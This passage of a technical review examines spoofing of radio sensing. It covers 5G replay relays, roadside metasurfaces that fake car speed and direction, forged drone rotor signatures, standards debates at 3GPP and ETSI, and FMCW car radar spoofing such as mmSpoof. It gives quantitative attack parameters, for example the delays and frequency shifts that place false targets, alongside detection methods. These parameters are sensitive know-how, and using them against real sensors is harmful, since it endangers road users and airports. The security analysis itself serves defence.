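Natanzi and Tang fixed their rules before generating the test data. On 24 simulated streets, their passive check, which needs no extra transmission, accepted every genuine target and no replays. The check grew weaker as the relay moved closer to the claimed position, accepting 12% of replays at a separation of 15 m and 56% at 10 m. They had originally named another method as their main one, which sends an extra beam via the wall. It accepted 5.3% of replays, above the limit of 5%, and they reported it as inconclusive. The simulated drone was a motionless point at the height of the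 base station. The passive check does not cover several cooperating relays or a relay with an antenna array.

The check is also poorly suited to the attack that Bartoletti and colleagues built. Natanzi and Tang assume a relay with a processing delay of 20 nanoseconds, about 200 times shorter than the delay on the testbed. The testbed radio's delay would make a monostatic false target appear at least 585 m beyond the radio. At that distance, with walls 15 m away, a real drone's wall echo returns within 3 degrees of its direct echo, but the method needs at least 10 degrees between them. In such a street, the check is inconclusive beyond about 170 m. To detect relays as slow as the testbed's, a network would need receivers that are physically hundreds of metres apart, as base stations already are.

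## A programmable surface beside the road: false speeds and directions

The 5G replay attack needs a radio that receives, amplifies and retransmits, and the slow electronics of the testbed's radio put every false target more than a kilometre away. A programmable metasurface only reflects, so it can act on signals from objects a few metres away. Shui, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)*, used theory and simulation to work out what a hostile surface could do beside a road. The surface changes the speed and direction that a roadside base station measures for a real passing car.

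The base station sends data to the car at 28 GHz through a narrow beam. Every 10 milliseconds, it estimates the car's distance, speed and direction from the signal the car reflects, then aims the next beam at the car's predicted position. A false reading therefore affects communication as well as sensing.

### Two echoes at the same distance

The base station receives the car's echo, the surface's echo and noise. In simplified form,

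y(t) = a·e^(j2πμt)·s(t − τ_car) + b·e^(jφ(t))·s(t − τ_surface) + z(t),

where s is the transmitted signal, a and b are the strengths of the two echoes, μ is the car's Doppler shift, φ is the phase the surface adds, the two τ are round-trip delays, and z is noise.

If the attacker keeps the phase φ constant, the surface's echo has no Doppler shift and looks like the echo from a road sign. Advancing the phase steadily, with φ(t) = 2πμ̃t, gives the echo a Doppler shift of μ̃, as if the stationary panel were moving. Real surfaces change phase in steps, which last 1 millisecond in the simulation. To produce a shift of 250 Hz, the surface advances its phase by a quarter of a cycle at each step.

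The delay matters because the base station can separate echoes by distance. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, it can tell apart delays that differ by about 2 nanoseconds, or 30 cm. In the simulation, the surface is 15.8 m from the base station and the car is 21.2 m away. An ordinary reflection from the surface would show up as a separate object 5.4 m closer than the car, and the base station could ignore it. The surface has to hold the signal for an extra 2 × 5.4/(3 × 10⁸) s, or 36 nanoseconds, so that both echoes appear at the same distance. It has to keep adjusting this delay as the car moves.

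The surface can only add delay, so the car must be farther from the base station than the surface is. The longest delay the surface can add sets the maximum distance. Shui and colleagues assume 0.32 microseconds, which adds (3 × 10⁸ × 0.32 × 10⁻⁶)/2 = 48 m of apparent range. The surface is 15.8 m from the base station, so it can affect cars between 15.8 and 63.8 m from the station. In a lane 21 m from the base station, that covers about 60 m of road in each direction.

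When the two echoes have the same delay, the simulated receiver reports the Doppler shift of the stronger one, because it tests every combination of delay and Doppler shift against the signal and reports only the highest peak. The car's echo is still in the data at its true Doppler shift, so a receiver that listed every peak at that distance might show two speeds for one car.

A 50 by 10 cm panel can reflect more energy to the base station than a car can, because it is flat and directs the reflection there. In the model, its radar cross-section is 4πηS²/λ², where S is the panel's area, η its efficiency and λ the wavelength. With the simulated efficiency of 0.8, this is about 219 m², compared with 5 m² for the car.

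### How far the readings can move

The simulated base station has 32 transmitting and 32 receiving antennas. The car travels at 10 m/s and is at an angle of 81.9 degrees to the row of antennas, almost directly opposite them. The surface is at 71.6 degrees.

With the beam anywhere between 78 and 84 degrees, no false Doppler shift overrode the real one. With the beam at 85 degrees, 3.1 degrees off the car, the attacker could make the base station read any speed from 0.1 to 60 m/s, an error of −9.9 to +50 m/s. The attack on this car therefore worked when the beam was already mostly missing it. The beam of a 32-antenna array is so narrow that, by the paper's array formula, a car 3.1 degrees from the centre receives only about 2% of the power it would receive there.

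The top of the speed range is probably too high, because Shui and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in the Doppler formula, 2v/λ, when they convert frequency shifts to speeds. Including it would halve the speeds.

The second reason is that the surface changes its phase in steps. Advancing the phase by 0.8 of a cycle at each step produces the same signal as turning it back by 0.2, just as wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards. The strongest false peak is the one nearest zero, whether the shift is positive or negative. The paper's proof considers only positive shifts, so it allows anything up to 1,000 Hz, one full cycle per step. But a reading of 60 m/s corresponds to 792 Hz in the paper's conversion, and the same phase steps create a peak about 14 times as strong at −208 Hz. The base station would report 60 m/s only if it ignored negative shifts. With both corrections, a surface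 that switches every millisecond could fake speeds up to about 19 m/s in either direction at this spot. A surface that switches faster could fake higher speeds. The basic attack still works, because making a moving car appear to stand still doesn't require a large shift.

The false speed causes the error in direction. Before estimating direction, the receiver removes the Doppler shift it has found and adds up the signal over the 10 milliseconds. If the shift is false, the car's echo partly cancels in this sum, while the surface's echo adds up. The receiver then compares phases across its antennas as if the signal came from the car. With the beam at 85 degrees and a false shift of at least 600 Hz, the receiver placed the car at about 92 degrees, an error that Shui and colleagues give as 11 degrees. With the beam on the car, the direction stayed correct.

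These extremes depend heavily on the settings. An earlier conference version, *Sensing Safety Analysis for Vehicular Networks with Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Saad and Chen, 2025), reported false speeds of 0.1 to 14.9 m/s for the same true speed, and direction errors of up to 65 degrees when the beam was 5 degrees off.

When the largest errors occur together, they also produce a speed so implausible that any tracking software could reject it. The base station calculates the car's speed by dividing the Doppler shift by the cosine of the measured direction. At 92 degrees this cosine is small and negative, so a shift of 600 Hz gives a speed of −184 m/s in the paper's formula.

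### From a false reading to a false trajectory

A trajectory is the sequence of positions and speeds the base station records as the car passes. Each false reading must fit the one before it to avoid suspicion. Shui and colleagues set three limits between consecutive readings. The speed may change at a rate of no more than 3 m/s². The position along the road may differ by at most 1 m from where the previous speed would have taken the car, and the position across the road may change by at most 0.3 m. They assume that the first reading is correct.

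Each false Doppler shift affects which shifts will work later, because a false direction misaims the next beam. The attacker therefore has to plan ahead. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program that tries actions and learns from a score. At each reading, the program receives the car's true state and the previous false reading, then picks a Doppler shift. The score is zero if the new reading stays within every limit. Otherwise it is negative, in proportion to the violation.

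The first version of the program tended to choose shifts too weak to override the real echo. The base station kept reporting correct readings, and these choices scored well because the correct readings were plausible. After the researchers blocked such choices, the second version produced working attacks but scored lower, meaning its trajectories fitted the limits less well.

The limits constrain speed much more tightly than position. With 10 milliseconds between readings, an acceleration of 3 m/s² changes the speed by 0.03 m/s. An attacker who stays within that limit would need almost 17 seconds to move the reading from 10 to 60 m/s, so the headline range does not apply to plausible trajectories. But a car at 10 m/s covers only 10 cm between readings, and the rule allows a position error of 1 m each time. Over 50 readings, which take half a second, the false car could drift 50 m from where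 its reported speed would put it. A check that only compares neighbouring readings would miss this drift, though one spanning half a second would easily find it.

The network then adds to the damage by steering its beam towards the false position. During the first 25 readings, a quarter of a second in which the car was close to the surface, the direction error reached 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees. The car's achievable data rate fell by up to 28% compared with correct tracking. After those 25 readings, the program without blocked choices could no longer control the measured direction, while the one with blocked choices still caused errors of up to about 7 degrees and reduced the data rate. The simulation measured lost data, and the consequences for road users depend on who else relies on the reading.

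### Rules that genuine trajectories obey

Checking acceleration alone will not catch an attacker who has trained against that check. Shui and colleagues instead looked for patterns over longer periods. A driver's movements follow an intention, such as staying in lane or changing lanes, and an attack program that only keeps neighbouring readings consistent does not reproduce the shape of a whole manoeuvre.

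They expressed these patterns in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity behaves over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each applied to a stretch of the sequence. One learned rule requires −0.0045x + 0.3247y − 7.9649 > 0 at every reading from the 14th to the 26th, where x is the position along the road and y the distance across it. This means the car must stay more than about 24.5 m to the side of the base station during those readings. Each rule gives a trajectory a score that is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it does not.

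An operator will have plenty of ordinary trajectories and few or no examples of attacks, so the method learns only from ordinary ones. A neural network compressed 480 trajectories into short descriptions, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into six types: three of straight driving, two of single lane changes and one of double lane changes. For each type, a second network learned a rule that separated it from the other five. The system assigns each new trajectory to the nearest type and raises an alarm if the trajectory breaks that type's rule.

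The six rules are easy to read, which is an advantage over most trained detectors, and reading them reveals a weakness. They use only position, so none compares the distance travelled with the reported speed. They also describe where cars drive on one simulated road, and another site would need its own rules.

The new detector was 74.17% accurate on 120 genuine and 120 spoofed trajectories. An alternative that flagged trajectories far from every cluster centre was 20.83% accurate. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate, so the gain of 53 percentage points over that alternative is a poor measure of how good the new detector is.

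Half the test trajectories were attacks, but attacks on a real road would be very rare. Suppose the detector's overall accuracy of 74.17% applies equally to genuine and spoofed trajectories, which it may not. If 10 cars in 10,000 are attacked, the detector would catch about 7 and raise false alarms for 25.83% of the other 9,990, or about 2,580 cars. Only about one alarm in 350 would be real, and a network that reacted to every alarm would disrupt far more journeys than the attacker.

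The calculation treats every car separately, but a panel bolted to a post stays in one place, so the alarms it causes would accumulate at one base station. If it attacked every passing car, alarms there would rise from about 26 per 100 cars to about 74, and an operator could see the difference within an hour on a busy road. The operator can detect the attack this way only if the detector's ordinary mistakes are not concentrated at particular sites. An attacker who targeted only a few cars would remain hidden among the false alarms.

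### Examining the echo first

*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (Chou, Shui and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works on the echoes after the receiver has corrected them for delay and Doppler shift but before it has built a trajectory. The echoes of the car and the surface reach the antennas from different directions, and their mixture leaves traces that a single position cannot show. By the time the base station has a trajectory, it has discarded most of what its antennas received.

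The input covers 32 antennas and 150 readings, or 9,600 numbers. The detection method reduces these to 168 by finding the main patterns across the antennas and then across time. It keeps the 15 that best separate genuine from spoofed examples and passes them to 100 small decision trees. Against a 16-element surface, the full method reached 93.82% accuracy, compared with 64.58% for decision trees given the original 9,600 numbers. It uses about 0.11 million arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 68.8 million for a standard recurrent neural network, so a roadside unit could run it continuously.

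With a 32-element surface, the detector recognised 9,909 of 10,000 spoofed examples and raised a false alarm on 42 of 10,000 genuine ones. With 10 attacks among 10,000 cars, it would catch nearly all of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five would be real. That rate is workable for an operator who can send someone to look, but a poor basis for automatic action. If only one car in 100,000 were attacked, about one alarm in 425 would be real.

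| | Trajectory rules | Echo detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reported positions | Signals across antennas and time |
| Training examples | Genuine only | Genuine and spoofed |
| Accuracy in simulation | 74.17% | 99.3% with a 32-element surface |
| False alarms per 10,000 cars | About 2,580, if errors are evenly split | About 42 |
| Main weakness | Learned for one road layout | Small surfaces and heavy noise |

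A smaller surface is harder to detect, and the detector's accuracy fell to 71.69% with 8 elements. Chou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, because a larger surface deceives more effectively but leaves clearer traces. However, their attack generator picks only Doppler shifts at which the false peak is at least as strong as the real one, so the small surface could still mislead the base station in many of the cases the detector missed.

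Heavy noise also hides the traces in the echoes. The trajectory rules held up better under such noise, so Chou and colleagues suggest using both. But they trained and tested their detector with the same attack method, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train against it, just as the first attacker trained against the acceleration limits. Every simulated scene contains one car at 10 m/s and at most one hostile surface. On a real street, a second car or a metal sign would add echoes, and nobody has shown that the detector can distinguish these from an attack.

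### The surface nobody has built

The adjustable delay is the least certain part of the attack. Shui and colleagues call 0.32 microseconds a typical value, citing *Adjustable-Delay RIS is Capable of Improving OFDM Systems* by An, Xu and colleagues, which studies surfaces for improving reception. In that paper, the value is a simulation setting that no hardware measurement supports. It equals 16 samples at 50 MHz, and the carrier frequency is 900 MHz, not 28 GHz.

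The proposed element would trap an incoming wave in a small resonant circuit and release it later, with a second, locally generated wave controlling the switch. An earlier version, *Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface-Enhanced OFDM Communications via Delay Adjustable Metasurface* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2021), bases this element on one physics paper from 2018 and models the reflected power as falling exponentially with the delay. The roadside simulation omits this loss. Even the 36-nanosecond delay needed in the worked example is long enough for a wave to travel almost 11 m through air, and the panel would have to produce that delay within a thin layer.

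Other parts of the roadside surface have been built. *Realization of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces with Space-Time Coded Metasurfaces*, a 2024 hardware study, describes a panel of 64 cells whose timed switching shifts the frequency of the reflection. Each cell has only two phase states, while the roadside model assumes finer control. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) used one surface indoors to reproduce the Doppler pattern of human movement and another to cancel it. If the roadside panel were 10% efficient instead of the assumed 80%, its radar cross-section would fall from 219 to about 27 m². This is still larger than the car's, but the attacker would have fewer usable Doppler shifts.

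The attacker also has to know where the car is. To match the delays, the surface needs the car's distance to within about 30 cm, updated several times a second or faster, and the planning program needs the car's true position and speed at every reading. Shui and colleagues assume that the attacker gets these by listening to the car's transmissions to the base station. Encrypting the position reports would remove the easiest source. An attacker could track the car with a camera or radar instead, but that would require more equipment and introduce more errors. To predict which false shifts will override the true one, the attacker must also know the base station's beam and the strength of the car's echo, which varies as a real car turns.

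No experiment has put these parts together beside a road. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found limited large-scale commercial use of metasurfaces and few publicly documented security incidents involving them. A first test could leave out the moving car and use a stationary reflector, a panel with a fixed delay line and a 28 GHz receiver to check whether the false peak can dominate the real one at all.

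## Drones that are not there: mobile networks watching the sky

Drones are an early target for mobile-network sensing because base stations can sense them relatively easily. The antennas already stand on masts and rooftops, with power, data links and licensed spectrum, and the sky contains fewer reflecting objects than a street. Airports also need a way to find drones whose pilots want to avoid notice and won't report their position, and detecting the drone's radio echo is one option.

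3GPP's security study for 5G sensing, *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026), covers only base stations that sense aerial objects for public safety or drone traffic management. 3GPP's application standards also emphasize drones. *Security, applications, management and protocols* (2026), a page on an unofficial tracker of 3GPP documents, lists 22 sensing changes that companies had proposed to the specification for drone systems by August 2026, compared with seven for spatial maps and three for vehicles.

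The companies behind the 2026 trials have published few measurements apart from the 6 km distance at which AT&T and Ericsson tracked a drone, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the systems meet the 5G limits on false alarms and missed detections.

A drone's echo is also faint. A draft status report from 3GPP assumes an average radar cross-section of −12.81 decibels relative to a square metre, or about 0.05 m², for a target flying at 200 m. The targets in the 5G replay simulation reflected 19 times as much, so a real drone with this cross-section would be easier to mask than those targets.

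### How rotors give a drone away

A bird and a small drone can return echoes of similar strength and fly at similar speeds, so a peak on the range-Doppler map does not show which of them it is. Their moving parts differ much more. Each of the drone's rotor blades moves towards the base station for half of its turn and away for the other half. This spreads part of the echo over a band of frequencies around the Doppler shift of the drone's body, an effect called micro-Doppler.

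The tip of a 12 cm drone blade turning 100 times a second moves at 2π × 0.12 × 100 = 75 m/s. At 3.5 GHz, this produces Doppler shifts (2v/λ) of up to 1,760 Hz on either side of the body's shift, which is only about 230 Hz for a drone flying at 10 m/s. A two-bladed rotor also returns 200 short flashes a second as its blades swing broadside to the station. A bird's wingtip moving at 5 m/s produces a shift of about 117 Hz, and many birds beat their wings only a few times a second.

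The software follows the signal from one distance over time and applies a Fourier transform to each short stretch of it. The result is a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequencies change. A rotor appears as a wide, regular band, and a wing as a slow, narrow wave. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns from labelled spectrograms of drones and birds. The rotor signal also helps the station detect a hovering drone, whose body has no Doppler shift and is hard to separate from the buildings.

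To record the rotor's shifts of ±1,760 Hz without ambiguity, the base station needs at least 3,520 measurements a second. With one every 10 milliseconds, it can record only ±50 Hz, and the rotor's frequencies fold on top of one another. Using every symbol of an ordinary 5G signal would provide 28,000 measurements a second, but dedicating them all to sensing would leave none for data. A monostatic station can avoid this conflict by sensing with the data symbols.

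Blades also reflect less than the body, so the station can detect a drone from farther away than it can classify it. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. If the blades' echo is 100 times weaker than the body's, a system that can barely detect the body at 6 km can detect the blades only within about 1.9 km. An airport therefore cannot infer from a trial's tracking range how far away the system can distinguish a drone from a gull.

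### Forging a drone, or hiding one

In November 2025, the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO and CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, proposed that 3GPP's security group study active attacks on drone sensing. Their *pCR KI on active attacks* (2025) calls such sensing mission critical. The network must not report drones that are not there or miss drones that are.

The group added the problem to its draft report, TR 33.777, as key issue 4. The February 2026 version describes two attacks. In the first, an attacker could send a signal with the micro-Doppler shift typical of rotors, making the station report a drone where there is none. In the second, the attacker could generate noise that hides a real drone's echo or makes the echo seem to come from somewhere else. Editor's notes leave the feasibility of the attacks, the description of the threat and the security requirements for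 further study.

The same draft lists ten proposed solutions, and none of them addresses key issue 4. Seven concern who may request sensing and receive the results. The other three protect the connection between the base station and the network function that processes its measurements, but a false echo enters the measurements before they are sent over that connection.

The mathematics of an echo suggests that the rotor attack is possible. If s(t) is the signal the base station sends, a drone returns

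y(t) = r(t) · s(t − τ),

where τ is the delay and r(t) describes how the body and rotors change the strength and phase of the echo over time. A relay that varies the strength and phase of its copy returns m(t) · s(t − τ′). If m(t) follows the same pattern as r(t), the classifier receives a drone's micro-Doppler. Neither pattern depends on s(t), so the attacker can impose a rotor pattern without knowing what the base station is sending. As with any reproduced measurement, retraining the classifier would not help.

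Experiments support parts of this argument. The 5G testbed replayed a live signal with a constant frequency shift, and an indoor metasurface reproduced the more complicated Doppler pattern of human movement. No one has yet combined the two to test a forged rotor signature on a mobile network.

The attacker also has an advantage in power, because an echo travels out and back while a relay's signal travels only one way after being amplified. Suppose a drone with a cross-section of 0.05 m² and a relay are both 1 km from the station and equally well placed in its beam. To match the drone's echo, the relay must radiate only about four billionths of the power that the station radiates in that direction. A relay on the ground, outside the main beam, would need more.

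Hiding a drone with noise takes much more power. The base station combines thousands of measurements so that the echo grows faster than the noise, and the attacker's noise has to overcome this gain. If a drone's echo is 100 times stronger than the background after processing, the attacker must raise the background about a hundredfold to hide it. A base station can measure its own background noise, so it would detect the increase.

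### The proposal to use unpredictable signals

At the security group's meeting in Goa in February 2026, Huawei, HiSilicon and ZTE proposed to close key issue 4. Their paper, *Conclude to the Key Issues of signal attacks* (2026), argues that the way a station sends and receives its sensing signal can be unpredictable to outsiders. The station could vary the waveform, carrier frequency, bandwidth, subcarrier spacing and clock synchronisation. The companies wanted to leave this to implementers and add no binding rules to the standard ("normative work").

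In a revised draft, Huawei, HiSilicon and ZTE dropped the argument about unpredictability and said only that no normative work was needed "in this release". The group did not approve this version either. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), the record of the meeting's documents, marks both the proposal and a separate conclusion by ZTE as "noted", without giving a reason. The group noted every proposed conclusion for the sensing study at that meeting, so the decision does not show that members rejected this particular argument.

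The study was still open months later, on 4 August 2026, when TR 33.777 was a draft at version 0.6.0, according to *Security, applications, management and protocols*. *Reading the record yourself*, another page of the same tracker, lists documents for it up to the security group's latest meeting. The group had therefore not issued a final report, so the proposal by Huawei, HiSilicon and ZTE should not be read as 3GPP's position.

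### What unpredictability can and cannot stop

Unpredictable symbols work well against an attacker who has to construct a matching signal. The receiver divides each received symbol by the one it sent. If the attacker guessed the symbols wrongly, the results have random phases and mostly cancel when the receiver adds them up, leaving noise instead of a false drone. A 100 MHz 5G signal has 3,276 subcarriers, so a wrong guess produces a peak about 3,276 times weaker than a matching signal of the same power, and combining several symbols increases the difference.

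Most of the settings on the companies' list are hard to keep secret, however. A mobile network has to let phones find its carrier frequency and subcarrier spacing, and an attacker can measure the bandwidth with a receiver. The content of the signal is easier to keep secret. A monostatic station does not have to share its sensing sequence with any other device, so it can choose a new random one each time. It can also sense with its ordinary encrypted data, which outsiders cannot predict.

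A replay like the one on the 5G testbed works even against a perfectly random sequence, because the relay copies whatever the station sends. Unpredictable signals therefore prevent spoofing with constructed signals, but not with replayed ones.

Even so, an unpredictable signal keeps a replayed drone from appearing closer to a monostatic station than the relay itself. If an airport puts a station at the centre of a secured area with a 1 km radius, a relay outside the fence cannot create a false drone inside it, however fast its electronics are. With the testbed's relay, the nearest false drone would appear about 1.6 km from the station.

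This protection depends on a signal that does not repeat, but OFDM's cyclic prefix copies the end of each symbol to its start. At 30 kHz subcarrier spacing, an attacker can use the prefix to learn about 7% of the symbol before that part is due, and send it early. The resulting echo would be much weaker, but a careful designer would have to allow for it.

A station can also check the direction a signal comes from. Suppose its antennas are 25 m above the ground. A drone 1 km away at a height of 200 m is 10 degrees above the horizontal, while a relay on the ground at the same distance is about 1 degree below it. At 6 km, the two are only about 2 degrees apart and harder to distinguish. An attacker on a tall building or a hillside could reduce the difference further. When a single station cannot separate the directions, comparing sites helps, as described for the 5G replay.

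| Attack | What unpredictable signals achieve | What else can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed false drone | The echo spreads out as noise | A rise in background noise |
| Replayed false drone | Keep it from appearing nearer than the relay | Timing, direction, comparison between sites |
| Noise that hides a drone | Nothing | A rise in background noise |

### Is this only ordinary interference?

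A second proposal at the Goa meeting, *Update to Key Issue #4* (2026) from Xiaomi, Huawei, ZTE and OPPO, calls the attacks theoretically possible but operationally infeasible. It would have marked the sections on threats and requirements "not applicable". According to 3GPP, the group also noted this document, so the question of feasibility stayed open.

The companies' first reason is that attackers do not know the sensing parameters or the current state of the channel, but an attacker can replay a signal without knowing either. Their second reason, that drowning out real echoes is easy to detect, is mostly right for noise. But an attacker who wants to fly a drone past the sensor for a minute may not care whether the operator notices the noise, as long as the operator cannot find the drone. The second reason also does not apply to a faint false echo, which need not drown out anything.

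Their third reason is that several sensing stations make the attack harder, and the geometry supports this. However, the draft study assumes that the transmitter and receiver are in the same place. An operator also gets this protection only if several stations cover the same part of the sky and their results are compared.

The companies also say that active attacks threaten all wireless systems, so singling out sensing could cause disproportionate concern. Jamming does affect radio systems generally, but a sensing system also cannot authenticate an echo, so it may report a forged one with confidence. A phone can reject a forged message, so interference mainly disrupts the user's service. Radar has long had the problem of forged echoes, but it is new to most mobile operators.

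3GPP could reasonably let manufacturers decide how to randomise the signal of a single monostatic station, rather than set a binding rule, because each can do this without agreeing anything with its competitors. Comparing measurements between sites is harder to leave to them. If neighbouring stations come from different manufacturers, they need compatible clocks and a common way to report delays, directions and signal strengths. Reports of only "drone" or "no drone" from each site would not contain enough information to locate a relay.

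### ETSI's broader requirements

ETSI's sensing group reached a different position in the same month, though for 6G. Its *Integrated Sensing And Communications (ISAC); Security, Privacy, Trustworthiness and Sustainability* (GR ISC 004, 2026) identifies 19 key issues, 15 on security and privacy and four on sustainability. The third is over-the-air manipulation, in which an attacker transmits signals to the sensing receiver so that it detects a false environment, which could trigger an unintended action.

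ETSI divides this threat into denial of service, where the receiver can no longer extract any information (as with jamming), and tampering, where the attacker changes the result. The distinction is useful for drone detection because an operator who knows that a sensor can't detect anything can send someone to look, while a false report gives no warning that something is wrong.

The document sets out two potential requirements. A 6G system should be able to identify possible attacks that use unauthorised transmissions, and it should protect sensing signals from tampering that would falsify the results. Unlike the proposals at the 3GPP meeting, the document treats manipulation as a problem the system should address, but it is a group report and is not binding.

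ETSI also gives no measure of success for either requirement. It does propose figures for a different threat, in which outsiders use the network's signals to locate objects themselves. For example, an unauthorised observer should miss more than half of all targets. A comparable test for manipulation could state how many replayed drones a system may accept and how many real ones it may reject. The wording of the requirements also leaves a gap, because a metasurface reflects the station's own signal instead of generating one, so a detector that looks only for unauthorised transmissions could miss it.

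The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is also preparing guidelines. China Mobile's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.s-isac* (2026), a draft for sensing in 5G and later networks, went to a meeting in September 2026.

### What a false or missed drone costs an airport

Reports of drones have already caused major disruption at airports. Copenhagen Airport stopped all flights for nearly four hours on the evening of 22 September 2025, and airlines cancelled about 100 flights. Danish police described two or three large drones but did not catch an operator.

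Munich Airport closed late on 2 October 2025 after drone sightings and reopened the next morning. According to the airport, the closure grounded 17 departures and diverted 15 arrivals, affecting nearly 3,000 passengers. Police could not tell in the dark what kind of drones people had seen. The airport closed again on the evening of 3 October, disrupting about 6,500 passengers. This time police patrols confirmed two sightings, but the drones left before officers could identify them.

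These closures followed reports of drones, not radio spoofing, and nobody has linked them to false echoes in a mobile network. They show how airports respond when they believe a drone is nearby, even if nobody can recover or identify it. A convincing false target could cause the same response once an airport relies on network sensing.

A missed drone can cost far more, since it could hit an aircraft. Let C be the cost of closing the airport and M the expected cost of ignoring a real drone, taking into account that most drones would not cause a crash. If p is the probability that the drone is real, closing makes sense when

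p · M > C, or p > C/M.

If ignoring a real drone is 20 times as bad as closing, the airport should close when the probability that a drone is present exceeds 5%. An attacker therefore only has to push the airport's estimate above 5%, and this threshold falls as the danger from a real drone rises.

Requiring repeated detections filters out random errors well. Suppose a station reports once a second and each report has a 2% chance of being a false alarm, which would produce about 1,730 false alarms a day. If the system waits for three in a row and the errors are independent, the expected number falls below one a day. A replay that continues for three seconds passes this test every time, so a system tuned only against random errors could produce very few false alarms and still be easy to deceive.

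An independent sensor is more useful against deception. A camera pointed at the reported position could confirm or rule out the drone before the airport closes, although it may fail in darkness, in fog or at long distance. If staff start ignoring the radio system after repeated false alarms, the attacker has made it easier for a real drone to get through.

Noise requires a different response. If a base station detects no drone when its background noise has risen a hundredfold, that is very little evidence that the sky is clear, and reporting clear airspace would fail the test that NTT DOCOMO and CableLabs set. The station should report that it cannot reliably detect drones. ETSI already provides for contextual information, including environmental conditions, to accompany a sensing result, and a noise warning could go there. An airport that received the warning could switch to another sensor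 or reduce traffic until the station could detect drones again.

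## Car radar: adding, removing and moving vehicles

Researchers have exploited the repeating sweeps of FMCW car radar in two ways. MadRadar, built at Duke University, measures the pattern of a radar's sweeps and then transmits matching ones. mmSpoof, built at UC San Diego and Northeastern University, returns the radar's own sweeps at a slightly different frequency. Both date from 2023. Their builders tested them outdoors with moving cars, but against research radars rather than those that manufacturers install.

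### From cables to open air

A false vehicle is convincing only if its distance and speed agree. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) forged both with a single rogue radar, making the victim radar register a phantom emergency stop and a phantom acceleration. They sent the signals through cables between two software radios.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is in Control?*, tested how false echoes sent over the air affected a car's driving decisions. They mounted a 60 GHz evaluation radar on a Lincoln test car, drove it around a car park at about 16 km/h and fed the radar's readings to Baidu's Apollo driving software. A driver carried out the software's decisions. The attackers knew the radar's settings beforehand. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, were the first to spoof a radar wirelessly in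 the 77 GHz band that most cars use, and did so without synchronising their transmitter to the victim radar. Their two reference radars stood 4 m apart, and the false objects moved forward at 0.016 m/s, much too slowly to pass for traffic.

In most early attacks, the attacker already knew the victim radar's waveform. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) points out that this is unlikely on a real road, where the next car could have any radar. MadRadar and mmSpoof are both designed to work without this knowledge.

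### How a change in frequency becomes a change in distance

Suppose a device at range R returns the sweep with its frequency raised by Δf. On a climbing sweep, the returning wave is normally lower than the outgoing one, so raising it brings the two closer together and the beat frequency, the difference between them, falls from f to f − Δf. Putting this into the range formula R = c·f/(2S), where S is the sweep rate, gives

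R′ = c(f − Δf)/(2S) = R − c·Δf/(2S).

The false target therefore appears c·Δf/(2S) nearer than the device. Lowering the frequency moves it farther away by the same amount.

The target can appear in front of the device even though the reflected copy cannot arrive before the original wave. This is because the radar works out distance by comparing frequencies rather than by timing the copy directly. On a climbing sweep, the transmitted frequency rises with time, so a copy whose frequency the device has raised looks like a wave that left the radar more recently and has not travelled as far. This works only because the signal sweeps. In the 5G replay experiment, a frequency shift changed only the target's apparent speed.

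The shift changes apparent speed here too. A shift of Δf adds Δf·T cycles of phase between sweeps that start a time T apart, which the radar measures as an extra speed of λ·Δf/2. According to *Radar Range Deception With Time-Modulated Scatterers* (Kozlov, Vovchuk and Ginzburg, 2023), radars have to tolerate large Doppler shifts to detect fast objects, and this inevitably ties their estimates of range and speed together.

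A frequency shift large enough to move a target 20 m would also imply an absurd speed, if the radar could measure it. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) solved this by using the fact that a radar cannot distinguish a phase change of one whole cycle from no change. The test radar started a sweep every 250 microseconds, so shifting the frequency by any multiple of 4 kHz added whole cycles between sweeps and did not change the measured speed. At the radar's sweep rate of 1.95 MHz per microsecond, each 4 kHz moved the target 31 cm, and 260 kHz moved it 20 m. One more kilohertz added a quarter of a cycle per sweep, which this 24 GHz radar measured as 6.25 m/s, while the distance changed by only another 8 cm. An attacker can therefore set the distance in steps of 4 kHz and use smaller shifts to set the speed.

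### Returning the radar's own sweep

To choose the shift, mmSpoof needs the radar's starting frequency, its sweep rate and the interval between sweeps. The device measured these values from the radar's transmissions. In about 100 trials at distances of 5 to 100 m, the median error was below 0.02% for the interval and 0.05% for the sweep rate. mmSpoof does not need the start time of each sweep, because it only alters the signal it receives.

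Vennam and colleagues put the device on a car 35 m from the radar and produced false targets at 25, 15 and 5 m. An echo from 5 m should be about 2,400 (7⁴) times as strong as one from 35 m. The researchers amplified the signal more for closer false targets, so a simple check on signal strength would not have caught the deception.

The driving test used a radar on a moving car, the device on a tripod, and lidar to record the true distance and speed. The device added constant offsets of 30 m to the distance and 2 m/s to the speed. Over more than 400 readings, the median error was 1.8% in distance and 2.7% in speed, and the false targets reached beyond 100 m. The paper reports these as "success rates" of 98.23% and 97.34%, but they measure how closely the readings matched the intended values, not how often an attack worked. A distance error of 1.8% is about half a metre in 30 m, which is too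 small for a driving system to detect. But the relative speed in the published run was only a few metres per second, so the test does not show how the device would perform on a motorway.

### Predicting the next sweep

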